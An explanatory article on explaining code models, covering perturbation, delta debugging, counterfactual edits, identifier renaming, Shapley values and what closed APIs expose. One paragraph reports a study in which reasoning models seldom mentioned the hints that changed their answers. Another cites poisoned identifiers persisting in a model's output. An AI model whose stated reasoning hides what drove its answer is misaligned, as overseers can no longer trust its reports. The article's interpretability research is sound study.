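# Explaining code models with and without access to their parameters

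## Code models, levels of access and two kinds of explanation

A code model is a neural network that takes code, or a programming task described in ordinary language, and returns code, text or a label. Programmers use code models to complete half-written functions, summarise unfamiliar files and flag likely security flaws. Nearly all code models are transformers, the network design also used in chatbots. As of late 2026, many of the strongest are general-purpose models that can also write code.

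Explaining a code model means finding out why it gave one output rather than another. How well outsiders can do this depends on what the developer releases. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes, so outsiders can only send it queries. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. A closed model is still open to its developer, so OpenAI can inspect every internal value of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, while its customers receive only text. Much of the argument over outside audits is about how much of this access developers should share.

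### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose a programmer types this and asks for the next piece of code:

```python
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 ==
```

Software first splits the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. `def` may be a single token and `is_even` two or three, but the split varies between models. Each token has a number that identifies its row in a large table. That row, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, is the token's starting vector. If `n` is a separate token in both lines, both copies start with the same vector.

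A stack of layers, often several dozen, then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. By the upper layers, the hidden state of the final `==` can carry information about the whole prompt, including that the code is comparing a remainder, that the divisor is 2, and that the function's name mentions evenness.

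To produce a prediction, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state, *h*, by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Row *i* gives a single score, or logit, for token *i*:

z_i = w_i · h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, `0`, `1` and `n`, with logits of 6, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403, 20 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again for the next one. Before applying the softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the top token nearly certain, and a high one makes the probabilities more even.

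Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, which here is about −0.055 for `0` and −3.055 for `1`. The difference between them, the log-odds, is 3. This equals the difference between the two logits because the sum in the softmax is the same for both tokens and cancels. Log-odds are therefore convenient to explain, because they keep changing when a probability is already close to 1 and can barely rise.

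A model that classifies code, for example as vulnerable or safe, works in much the same way until the last step, where a far smaller matrix gives one score per label.

### Three meanings of "embedding"

People in this field use the word "embedding" for three different objects, including token embeddings and hidden states, and the distinction matters for what can be learned from a closed model. A token embedding is the starting vector that the table assigns to a vocabulary entry, and it is the same in every program. A hidden state, which many papers call a contextual embedding, depends on the surrounding code. In the example above, the two copies of `n` share a token embedding, but their hidden states soon differ because the copy after `return` has the whole function header as context.

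Companies also sell embeddings. A customer sends text to an embedding service and gets back one vector for the whole text. Texts on related subjects get vectors that lie close together. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* suggests using embeddings for code search. A developer computes a vector for every Python function in a repository and another for a query in plain English, then ranks the functions by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. OpenAI's vectors have 1,536 or 3,072 numbers by default and come from two dedicated models, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large. Its chat and coding models do not produce them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has no embedding model. Anthropic's *Embeddings* refers customers to Voyage AI, whose voyage-code-4 is built for code retrieval.

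A purchased voyage-code-4 embedding shows how voyage-code-4 represents a function, but it gives no direct evidence of how Claude represents the same function. Anyone who tries to explain a closed code model from such embeddings is, in practice, studying a different network.

### Model-agnostic and white-box methods

A model-agnostic method, also called a black-box method, uses only inputs and outputs. The usual tool is perturbation, a deliberate change to the input made to see how the output changes. A researcher might rename `is_even` to `f`, or delete `% 2`, and record each time what happens to the probability of `0`. The result is often an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed. In its simplest form:

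attribution of a part = log p(output given the full input) − log p(output given the input without that part)

Suppose the probability of `0` starts at 0.95, falls to 0.93 when the function loses its name and to 0.30 when `% 2` disappears. The name then scores about 0.02 and the operator about 1.15. (These figures are invented, but the calculation is the one that real studies make, with refinements.)

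This procedure uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a transformer, an older kind of network or a set of handwritten rules. But two networks can produce identical probabilities for every prompt through quite different hidden states, and changing the input cannot distinguish them. Perturbation can show that a prediction depends on `% 2`, but not where or in what form the network holds that information.

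A white-box method reads or changes parameters, gradients or internal vectors. A gradient measures how much the output score would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly, and computing the gradient requires the parameters. With the same access, a researcher can copy the hidden state of `==` at the twentieth layer, train another model to extract information from it, or overwrite it and see what the network then predicts. Attribution scores can be computed from gradients, or without internal access by deleting parts of the input.

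An explanation produced by any method must be judged on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what produced the output. An explanation can convince a programmer and still be unfaithful. Most people who look at the example would attribute the output to the name `is_even`, because human readers use the name to work out what the function is for. If renaming the function barely changes the probability, that explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

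Greater access to a model does not guarantee a correct explanation. White-box methods start from quantities inside the network, but finding that a vector contains information about the divisor does not show that the network used that information in this case, which takes a separate experiment. Perturbation can also mislead, because a program with a line missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's reaction to it may be a poor guide to how it treats normal code.

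### Levels of access

Between a chat window and a full set of training files there are several intermediate positions.

| Access | What an outsider gets back | What it adds for explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Generated code or text, sometimes with a summary of the model's reasoning | Perturbation works, but the researcher has to estimate probabilities by repeating each query |
| Log-probabilities | The log-probability of each token produced, often with those of a few alternatives | Small shifts become measurable from a single query |
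| Fine-tuning | A further-trained copy to query; the parameters stay with the developer | Experiments on how new training examples change behaviour |
| Weights | Every parameter, and through them every hidden state, logit and gradient | All white-box methods, including changes made inside the running network |
| Training data | The code and text from which the model learned | Checks on whether an output repeats, or a test problem resembles, something in training |

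The rows do not form a strict hierarchy. A company can sell fine-tuning without providing log-probabilities, and developers of open-weight models commonly publish the weights but not the training data.

Small changes in a model's predictions are much easier to detect with log-probabilities than with text alone. With text alone, estimating the probability of `0` requires running the prompt many times and counting. If the true value is 0.95, 100 runs will usually produce between 91 and 99 zeros, so a perturbation that lowers the value to 0.90 can easily go unnoticed. An interface that returns log-probabilities gives the value directly.

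### What closed code models return in late 2026

The most capable closed models now return mostly text. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, without support for log-probabilities or custom temperature values. The model's reference page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists fine-tuning and embeddings as unsupported.

Perturbation studies cost more when researchers cannot lower the temperature, because they must run each version repeatedly to separate the effect of a deleted line from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose a researcher deletes each line of a 40-line function in turn, then runs the original and the 40 variants 100 times each, with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per run. At OpenAI's standard rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, explaining that one function costs about $225.

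OpenAI's smaller models allow more access. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters whenever reasoning effort is set to anything other than "none". Reasoning effort controls how much working text a model generates before its answer. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that log-probabilities remain available on them with reasoning off.

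Other accounts of OpenAI's models disagree on this point. Microsoft, which sells the same models through its Azure cloud, has listed log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models, with no exception for when reasoning is switched off, but developers on OpenAI's forum report getting them. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user received log-probabilities for the chosen token from all four models they tested (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4). GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per token, but the other three gave a server error as soon as the user asked for two. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from its mini version. In a separate thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a request to GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities, but the same request returned none when the answer had to follow a fixed data format.

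OpenAI's wording ties the restriction to reasoning being on rather than to the model itself, which largely reconciles these reports. The errors look more like maintenance oversights than policy, though OpenAI has not explained them in those threads. GPT-6.1 Terra runs at medium effort by default, so a study that turns reasoning off to get log-probabilities examines the model in a different mode from the one most customers will use.

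OpenAI, too, is phasing out fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the self-serve fine-tuning service have been unable to start using it since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers can keep querying models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model.

Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* marks both log-probability parameters as "Ignored". The layer silently drops most unsupported fields, so a script that requests log-probabilities will run without an error but won't receive them. Anthropic directs customers to its native interface for several features the layer lacks, such as prompt caching and summaries of the model's thinking, but does not name log-probabilities among them.

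Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models, and within about a year users reported that they were missing from newer ones. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and announced that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." That is an overstatement, because log-probabilities show how the model ranked the alternatives for each token but not the computation behind the ranking. In April 2026 a developer on Google's forum, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported an error message indicating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support log-probabilities, although the same code had worked until that day. Another user replied that they had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 as well. By August, however, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models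 (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found the feature missing from those two models but working on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The loss on 2.5 may have been temporary, or it may have affected only some versions. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* describes a newer Google interface that has no fields for log-probabilities. These are users' reports and can go out of date within weeks, but they suggest the same trend as the documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

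A code model's own account of why it wrote something is no substitute for either kind of explanation. The account is one more output of the same network, and nothing forces it to describe the computation that produced the code. Reasoning models also generate working text before they answer, but developers often withhold it. In a sample GPT-5 response that Microsoft publishes, 1,792 of the 2,919 tokens generated are hidden reasoning. The customer sees the count and can request a summary, which may not arrive, and Microsoft warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning by other means may breach its usage policy. Even the full text can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet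 mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, in about 39%. Stated reasons can still suggest what to test, and a perturbation can then check them like any other guess.

### The price of a model that can be opened

A researcher who wants hidden states and gradients has to work with an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate is now a year old and covers general ability, so the lag on difficult programming work could well be longer. A few months' lag matters little to someone studying how transformers represent Python syntax, but it matters more to someone who wants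 to explain a particular mistake by the model a company uses, because the open model may not make that mistake.

Besides letting researchers look inside a model, open weights let them rerun experiments on it for as long as they keep a copy of its parameters. Closed models can be withdrawn. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for programming agents, to developers on 14 January 2026 and shut it down on 23 July. It also set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining GPT-4 snapshots, on which some of the earlier work on explaining code models relied. Once a closed model is shut down, outsiders cannot rerun experiments on it without a special arrangement with the company.

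## Deleting and replacing code to find what a prediction depends on

Deleting one part of a program at a time, as in the attribution formula above, misses cases where two parts carry the same information, because removing either one alone has no effect. In 2021, two research groups published methods that search over combinations of changes. One group deleted as much of a program as it could without changing the model's prediction, and the other looked for the smallest replacement that changed it.

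### Shrinking a program while the prediction stays the same

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, borrowed a technique called delta debugging. Zeller and Hildebrandt had introduced it to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often contained long web pages of which only a small part caused the crash. Rabin and colleagues replaced the crash with a prediction. Their tool, Sivand, searches for a shorter program that still gets the original output from the model:

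1. Split the program into two parts and query the model with each part alone. If one part produces the original prediction, discard the rest and start again with that part.
2. Otherwise, query the model with each version that leaves out one part. If one of these versions keeps the prediction, continue with it.
3. If nothing has worked, split the program into twice as many parts and repeat both tests.
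4. Stop when the parts are single tokens and every deletion changes the prediction.

The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one of the remaining tokens changes the prediction. It may not be the shortest possible, because removing two tokens together could leave the prediction unchanged. Guaranteeing the shortest result would mean testing up to 2ⁿ subsets of a program with *n* tokens, whereas delta debugging needs on the order of *n*² queries at worst.

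Take a six-line function with its name hidden:

```python
def ???(path):
    file = open(path)
    words = file.read().split()
    file.close()
    count = len(words)
    return count
```

Suppose a model predicts the name `count_words` for any text that contains both `words` and `count`. With whole lines as the unit, delta debugging first tries lines 1–3, which lack `count` and lose the prediction, and then lines 4–6, which keep it. Next it tries line 4, which loses the prediction, and lines 5–6, which keep it. Line 5 alone also keeps it, so the search ends after five queries, whereas testing every non-empty subset of the six lines would take 63. If one word had appeared only in line 3 and the other only in line 6, both halves would have lost the prediction and the search would have moved on to smaller parts. With tokens as the unit, the algorithm could reduce line 5 to `count words`.

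Real models gave similar results. Code2Vec, a network that predicts the names of Java methods, correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. A programmer could have recognised the method from its call to the parent class, from the type of its parameter or from `setContentView`, a function that sets up an Android screen. Deleting single characters, Sivand reduced the method to this:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
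```

The first `onCreate` is the name to predict, and the second is a call inside the method. The model's score for the name was still 0.98 after Sivand shortened `super` to `s` and `setContentView` to `View`. The score fell to 0.46 a few steps later, rose to 0.86 as the deletions continued, and ended at 0.79.

Rabin and colleagues tested four models on two tasks. Code2Vec and a related model, Code2Seq, predicted method names. A transformer and a recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens in sequence, looked for wrongly used variables in Python functions. When the predictions were correct, Sivand removed an average of 62% of the removable tokens for Code2Vec, 61% for Code2Seq, 89% for the transformer and 94% for the recurrent network. In the variable task, Sivand had to keep every occurrence of a variable because the model's prediction points to one of them. The recurrent network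 usually needed only a few tokens besides those occurrences.

Slightly more code could be deleted without changing the prediction when it was wrong (64.8% on average) than when it was correct (62.9%). A prediction that depends on very little code is therefore not especially likely to be wrong. Models that agree on an answer may also rely on different code. In one function, the programmer had passed `mtime` where `name` belonged. The reduced program for the recurrent network kept the faulty call, while the one for the transformer also kept a later assignment to `mtime`, which looks odd because the variable has already appeared. Both are reasonable clues to the bug. Rabin and colleagues concluded that their models relied on small patterns, and that whether the function as a whole made sense had little effect on their predictions. They left a user study for later, so their results do not show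 whether programmers find such fragments helpful.

Sivand needs no parameters because each step only checks whether the output has changed. This check is easy for a classifier. A closed model that writes code, however, may produce a different but equivalent program each time, so the researcher must define what counts as the same output and repeat each query. An unlucky sample can then make the search discard code that mattered. Repeating queries is also expensive. In the variable task, Sivand generated about 240 shortened versions per function, and running each one 100 times would cost roughly $1,300 at the rates and run lengths in the earlier GPT-6 Astra example. Delta debugging is still used on black-box language models, though. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to the worked examples that users put in prompts.

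### Code that is enough and code that is needed

Line 5 of the example function is sufficient for the model to predict `count_words`, but not necessary. Deleting only that line leaves `words` in line 3 and `count` in line 6, and the prediction stays the same. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) bases a stricter method on this distinction. It divides a program into "wheat", the features that define the prediction, and "chaff", everything else. The wheat must be the shortest part of the program that is both sufficient, meaning that the model makes the same prediction from it alone, and necessary, meaning that the prediction changes when it is removed from the full program.

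In the example, lines 5 and 6 together pass both tests, and so do lines 3 and 5. More than one set of lines can therefore satisfy even this stricter definition, and a tool that reports only one set gives an incomplete explanation.

In one of their real cases, a graph-based model called seq-GNN correctly named a Java method `addItem`. The statement `log("Add item;")` alone was enough to produce the name, but deleting it barely changed the model's probabilities. The expression `mItems.add()` was also enough, and without it the model predicted `retQueue`.

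Delta debugging is poorly suited to finding wheat. It works best when adding code to a sufficient fragment never changes the prediction, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks, as the falling and rising score for `onCreate` suggests. On the `addItem` method, it got stuck on a fragment that still contained irrelevant code. Wang and colleagues instead tested single statements first, then pairs, then groups of three. After finding a suitable group, they removed tokens from it or replaced them with words the model had never seen. Across more than a million programs, they never needed more than three statements.

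The wheat was small for all four models they studied, which included Code2Vec and CodeBERT, an early transformer for code. It averaged about 6 to 10 tokens, depending on the model and dataset, and never exceeded 15. Delta debugging with the same two tests left 10 to 17 tokens on average. In 49% to 78% of cases, each statement in the wheat was only a single identifier, the programmer's name for a variable or function.

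Wang and colleagues call Sivand flawed because deleting the features it finds almost never changes the prediction. Their objection is sound if someone presents Sivand's output as the reason for a prediction. But it does not contradict Rabin and colleagues' main finding, that a few tokens are often enough for the model to make the same prediction.

### Replacing tokens to change the answer

Programmers who receive an automated warning often want to know what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) therefore explains a prediction by showing an edit to the code that would have made the model give a different label. The method was applied to three classifiers at Facebook, all similar in design to BERT, an early transformer for text. Given a proposed code change, one classifier predicted whether it would slow the software down, another whether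 its test plan needed a screenshot, and the third whether it could spread untrusted data.

The method uses a second model, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks using the code on both sides. The search first masks one token, and the masked language model generates likely replacements. The search inserts each one into the code and queries the classifier again. If no replacement flips the label, the search takes the most promising candidates and replaces another token in each. When it changes an identifier, it changes every occurrence, because engineers at Facebook had found partial renaming implausible.

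In an example from Cito and colleagues, a programmer replaces an optimised function, `genStoreHandle`, with a general one, `genHandle`, and adds other code. The classifier predicts a slowdown. Replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` removes the warning, so the programmer knows where to look first.

Three Facebook engineers and researchers judged 30 predictions, each shown with an explanation. They found the explanations useful in 25 cases and correctly judged whether the classifier was right in 26. The study did not measure how well they would have done without explanations. Explanations that pointed to irrelevant code or proposed absurd edits helped them recognise false alarms.

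Cito and colleagues also compared the edits with reasons that experts had written for the untrusted-data task. In 10 of 11 code changes, at least one of the top five explanations overlapped with the expert's reason by half or more. They had started with 30 changes but dropped those for which the method found no explanation of five tokens or fewer. Two of the authors judged the overlap themselves. On the same 11 changes, a method that only deletes tokens found no explanation in four cases. Replacement seems to have helped, but the sample is too small to say how much.

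The method needs only labels and scores from the classifier. Cito and colleagues had also tried integrated gradients, which need internal access, but did not get useful explanations. The masked language model can be a separate open model, although its suggestions then determine which edits the search can find. A search took between 30 seconds and 10 minutes.

Cito and colleagues define an edit as explaining a prediction only if the correct answer changes along with the model's answer. If only the model's answer changes, the edit has exposed a weakness in the model. Their algorithm cannot distinguish these cases because it has no access to the correct answers. It relies on the classifier being accurate on natural code, an assumption that is least safe for the doubtful predictions people most want explained.

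Wang and colleagues give an example of such a weakness. Code2Vec correctly named a factorial function, but after the two sides of a multiplication were swapped, none of its top five predictions came close. Its new top prediction also had a higher probability than the correct name had before the swap. The swap doesn't change the function's result, so a programmer learns little from the changed prediction about why the original one was correct.

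### Unnatural programs

Deleting code can produce fragments far from a model's training data, such as `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. Code2Vec still names this one correctly, but it may be using different clues than it used in the original method. Shapley values, which average the effects of many combinations of deletions, can have the same problem.

Keeping the code valid is a partial remedy. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) compares delta debugging with Perses, which follows the programming language's grammar and so tries only valid programs. Perses removed 20% more tokens on average and took about half as long on large programs.

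Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, went further and required the reduced code to compile. They studied models that detect security flaws. After shrinking each program that a model had correctly flagged, they checked whether it still contained the flaw, mainly using Infer, a conventional program analyser. On a synthetic dataset of buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it, three models found 95–99.7% of the flawed programs. Counting only cases where the reduced program still contained the flaw lowered this to 58–63%. On code from real projects, the models found 55–70%, and the same check lowered this to 46–61%.

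In many cases, then, code without the flaw was enough to trigger the warning. This is strong evidence that the model relied on something else, but code that compiles can still be unusual. One of the reduced programs has an empty, endless loop where the original copied data. A model that has seen few such programs might flag this one for reasons that played no part in its first prediction. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses delta debugging to help a language model translate COBOL programs, describes a similar risk in ordinary debugging, where the shortened input may fail for a different reason if the test checks only whether the program fails.

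Wang and colleagues tested this problem by retraining the models on data that included shortened programs, so that such programs would no longer be unfamiliar. The added programs had labels that 458 students and 84 professional developers had checked. After retraining, WheaCha found the same wheat as before in 92% to 97% of programs, whereas Sivand gave the same explanation in only 38% to 46%. This supports WheaCha's results for those models, although retraining produces a new network. Outsiders can't perform this check on a closed model, so validating a method that needs only queries may still require greater access.

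### Renaming identifiers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties with behaviour-preserving transformations, which change a program's text but not what it does. A simple example is renaming a local variable everywhere it appears. The code remains valid, and for many tasks the correct answer stays the same, so a change in the model's answer is easier to interpret.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (September 2026) used this approach to study how heavily language models rely on identifiers. They replaced names with similar words, with neutral placeholders such as `var0`, or with misleading names from an unrelated program. In one task, the models judged whether a description matched a piece of code. Half the descriptions were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

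| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 71.5% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |

Misleading names also gave the worst results in code search, summarisation and completion. In completion, where the models had to finish a partly written function, they lowered the share of correct solutions by 17% to 34% relative to the original names. Placeholders generally lowered it much less, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with placeholders (89.4%) than with the original names (86.2%).

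A model's score could fall simply because it had lost useful information. To test whether misleading names pulled answers in a particular direction, Shen and colleagues had the models choose between the correct description and a description of the program the names came from. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 52.4%. The other three models fell from about 99% to between 73% and 79%. Placeholders had barely affected these three, so the meaning of the new names must account for most of their drop.

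The effect was much smaller when the answer was available in nearby code. Shen and colleagues renamed only 317 variables whose types were clear from their use. Accuracy at identifying the types changed by at most about three percentage points, and no change from the original names was statistically significant. *When Names Disappear* (2025), however, reports that models became worse at predicting the result of running a program after its identifiers had lost their meaning, though this task also should not depend on names. The two findings are compatible, since tracing a program's execution takes many more steps than recognising that a variable holds a list.

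Attempts to make models rely less on names had limited success. Shen and colleagues added examples of renamed code to the prompt, or told the models to replace all names with placeholders before answering. Both approaches improved some summaries of misleadingly named code, but neither made them as good as the summaries of code with its original names. Training smaller models further on code with placeholders improved their summaries of misleadingly named code but worsened those of code with its original names. For CodeT5, an open model, the summary score rose from 11.7 to 15.0 on misleading names and fell from 22.6 to 20.9 on original names. Training on equal parts ordinary and renamed code preserved the score on original names but raised the score on misleading ones only to 12.3.

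The models in this study are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the effects may differ in size in newer models. There is some evidence that the tendency persists. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructing readable code from a deliberately obscured version. Wrong but plausible names from the obscured code reappeared in its reconstruction, though this does not show that the model misunderstood what the code did.

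In one of Shen and colleagues' completion examples, the original function calculates how far numbers lie from their average. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly both with its original names and with placeholders. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code to count odd and even numbers, even though the line it had to continue from calculated an average. The output therefore depended on the names, but the comparison cannot show whether the network failed to detect the calculation or detected it and gave the names more weight. Telling these apart requires access to the hidden states.

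## Shapley values for GPT-4 and other models behind an API

Shapley values credit each part of an input with its average effect over every combination of the other parts. This gives redundant parts more credit than deleting one part at a time does. Lloyd Shapley proposed the values in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee used them as the basis of SHAP, a method for explaining machine-learning models. The calculation needs only inputs and scores, so it works on GPT-4 as well as on an open-weight model, as long as the researcher can score GPT-4's output.

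### How Shapley values divide the credit

For an input with *n* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is:

φ_i = Σ_S w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

*S* is a set of parts that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of parts in it, and the sum runs over all such sets. v(S) is the model's score for the original output when the input contains only the parts in *S*, so the expression in square brackets is the change in score from adding part *i*. If the parts are added in random order, the weight w(S) is the probability that the parts added before *i* are exactly those in *S*. With three parts, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other part and 1/3 for the set of both. *Genshin* (2024) uses the same formula to rank tokens in models that detect spam or judge the sentiment of a text.

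Suppose a model has to complete a function, and its score is the probability of a particular completion. The score is 0.1 with neither the function's name nor its docstring (a short description in plain language), 0.5 with either one alone and 0.6 with both. Adding the name raises the score by 0.4 if it comes before the docstring and by 0.1 if it comes after. The name's Shapley value is the average over these two orders, (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25, and the docstring's is the same. Measuring each one's contribution by removing it from the full input would give only 0.1, because the two are largely redundant.

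The two Shapley values add up to 0.5, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.6. This always holds, but it doesn't show how the parts work together. Three quite different models can give the same Shapley values:

| How the model uses the two parts | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Loss from removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
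| Each adds a fixed amount | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A programmer who wants to know whether the docstring can go has to look at the separate scores, since the average hides the answer.

### Queries, sampling and absent parts

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the input's parts, and an input with *n* parts has 2ⁿ subsets. Eight parts require 256 scores, 20 parts require about a million, and 200 tokens, each treated as a part, require about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

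In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample. They can draw random orders, add the parts one by one, record each change in score and average the changes for each part. The estimates are noisy, and halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. According to *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026), KernelSHAP, a widely used sampling method, makes roughly 2*p* + 2,048 queries for an input of *p* tokens. That is about 3,048 queries for 500 tokens. At the rates and run lengths in the earlier GPT-6 Astra example, one explanation would cost up to $168, even if the researcher ran each version only once.

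Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum for calculating Shapley values at a couple of hundred queries. Open-weight models are usually cheaper to query for anyone who runs them on their own hardware, and they give access to gradients, which allow a faster version of the calculation.

Researchers must also decide what counts as removing a part of the prompt. They can delete it, put a placeholder such as "..." in its place, or swap in something of the same kind. Mindful Modeler describes an example in which other place names replace the one in the prompt. The sentence stays plausible, but the attribution then measures the effect of naming the original place rather than another, not the effect of naming a place at all. In code, deleting the name `count_words` can produce very different scores from replacing it with `count_lines`, and neither baseline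 is correct for every purpose.

### Scoring output that can take any form

With an open-weight model, a researcher can supply a shortened prompt followed by the original output and add up the log-probabilities of the output's tokens. This is called teacher forcing, because the researcher fixes each output token regardless of what the model would have written. It gives a precise score even when the shortened prompt makes the original output unlikely.

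An API that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens it generates gives no score for the original output when a shortened prompt leads the model to write something else. For a single token, the API's list of likely alternatives may be enough, provided the original token is still on it. Explaining a whole answer takes more work. In Mindful Modeler's example, an eight-token question and a six-token answer give 48 attributions, one for each pair of question and answer tokens.

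Without log-probabilities, a researcher can restrict the model to fixed labels and score 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. This measure is crude because the score may stay at 1 even when the label's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60. Repeated queries give a finer score but cost more.

For free-form output, researchers usually let the model answer each shortened prompt and measure how similar the new text is to the original answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) estimates a Shapley value for each prompt token in this way, comparing the words in the two answers and giving more weight to rare ones. The Shapley values then depend on the similarity measure as well as on the model. For example, two programs that do the same job with different variable names may score as very different on a word-based measure.

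SHAP's software offers another route that uses a second neural network. According to SHAP's documentation, to explain a model available only as a function, the user must supply a "similarity model" whose parameters are accessible. The closed model generates a new output for each altered input. The similarity model then takes that new output as input and calculates the log-odds of each token in the original output against all alternatives. These numbers look like the closed model's log-odds, but they come from the similarity model.

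SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* shows how much this can matter. It explains an open model's one-sentence summary of a news article about Welsh rugby, first with the model's true log-odds and then as if the model were behind an API. For the summary's opening word, "New", the true log-odds gave the most credit to a passage about the new chairman succeeding his predecessor. The API version gave the most credit to a sentence about three players joining a French club, whose two halves had scored close to zero with the true log-odds. The phrase naming the new chairman's post fell from third place to fourteenth. The results differed even though the API version used the same network as its similarity model. One word in one summary is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the two procedures are not interchangeable.

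### GPT-4 and programmers' eye movements

Programmers' behaviour could help explain the behaviour of code models if the models rely on the same code that programmers read most closely. Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on code summarisation in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*. They used eye-tracking data from 671 trials, in which 27 programmers each read and summarised 24 or 25 Java methods. They calculated how often and for how long the programmers fixed their gaze on each token.

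Li and colleagues then had six models summarise the same 68 methods. Three were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 with two human-written summaries in its prompt as examples. The others were StarCoder, Code Llama and NeuralCodeSum, an early transformer for this task, all of which researchers can run themselves. SHAP gave a score for each pair of an input token and an output token. They added up the absolute values of these scores across the summary to get one importance score per input token.

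For each method, they ranked the tokens by importance to a model and by programmers' gaze, and measured how well the rankings agreed. For every model, the correlation with the programmers' ranking was statistically significant for at most 22% of the methods. Between any two models, it was significant for 85%.

Even the significant correlations between models and programmers were a mix of positive and negative. Most were close to 0.5 or −0.5, and their average for each model ranged from −0.33 to 0.01. Few were near zero, partly because a weak correlation over the few tokens of a short method rarely reaches significance. Between models, the averages were all positive, from 0.55 to 0.76. Giving GPT-3.5 human-written examples made its summaries more like those of humans but did not bring its attributions closer to human gaze.

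The models relied more than the programmers did on comments, return values, literals and assignments. They relied less on method calls and on names defined outside the method.

Models also did not write better summaries when their attributions were closer to human gaze. An expert rated each summary for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability. The correlations between these ratings and agreement with human gaze ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and none was significant. NeuralCodeSum wrote the worst summaries, but its attributions were moderately similar to those of the other models.

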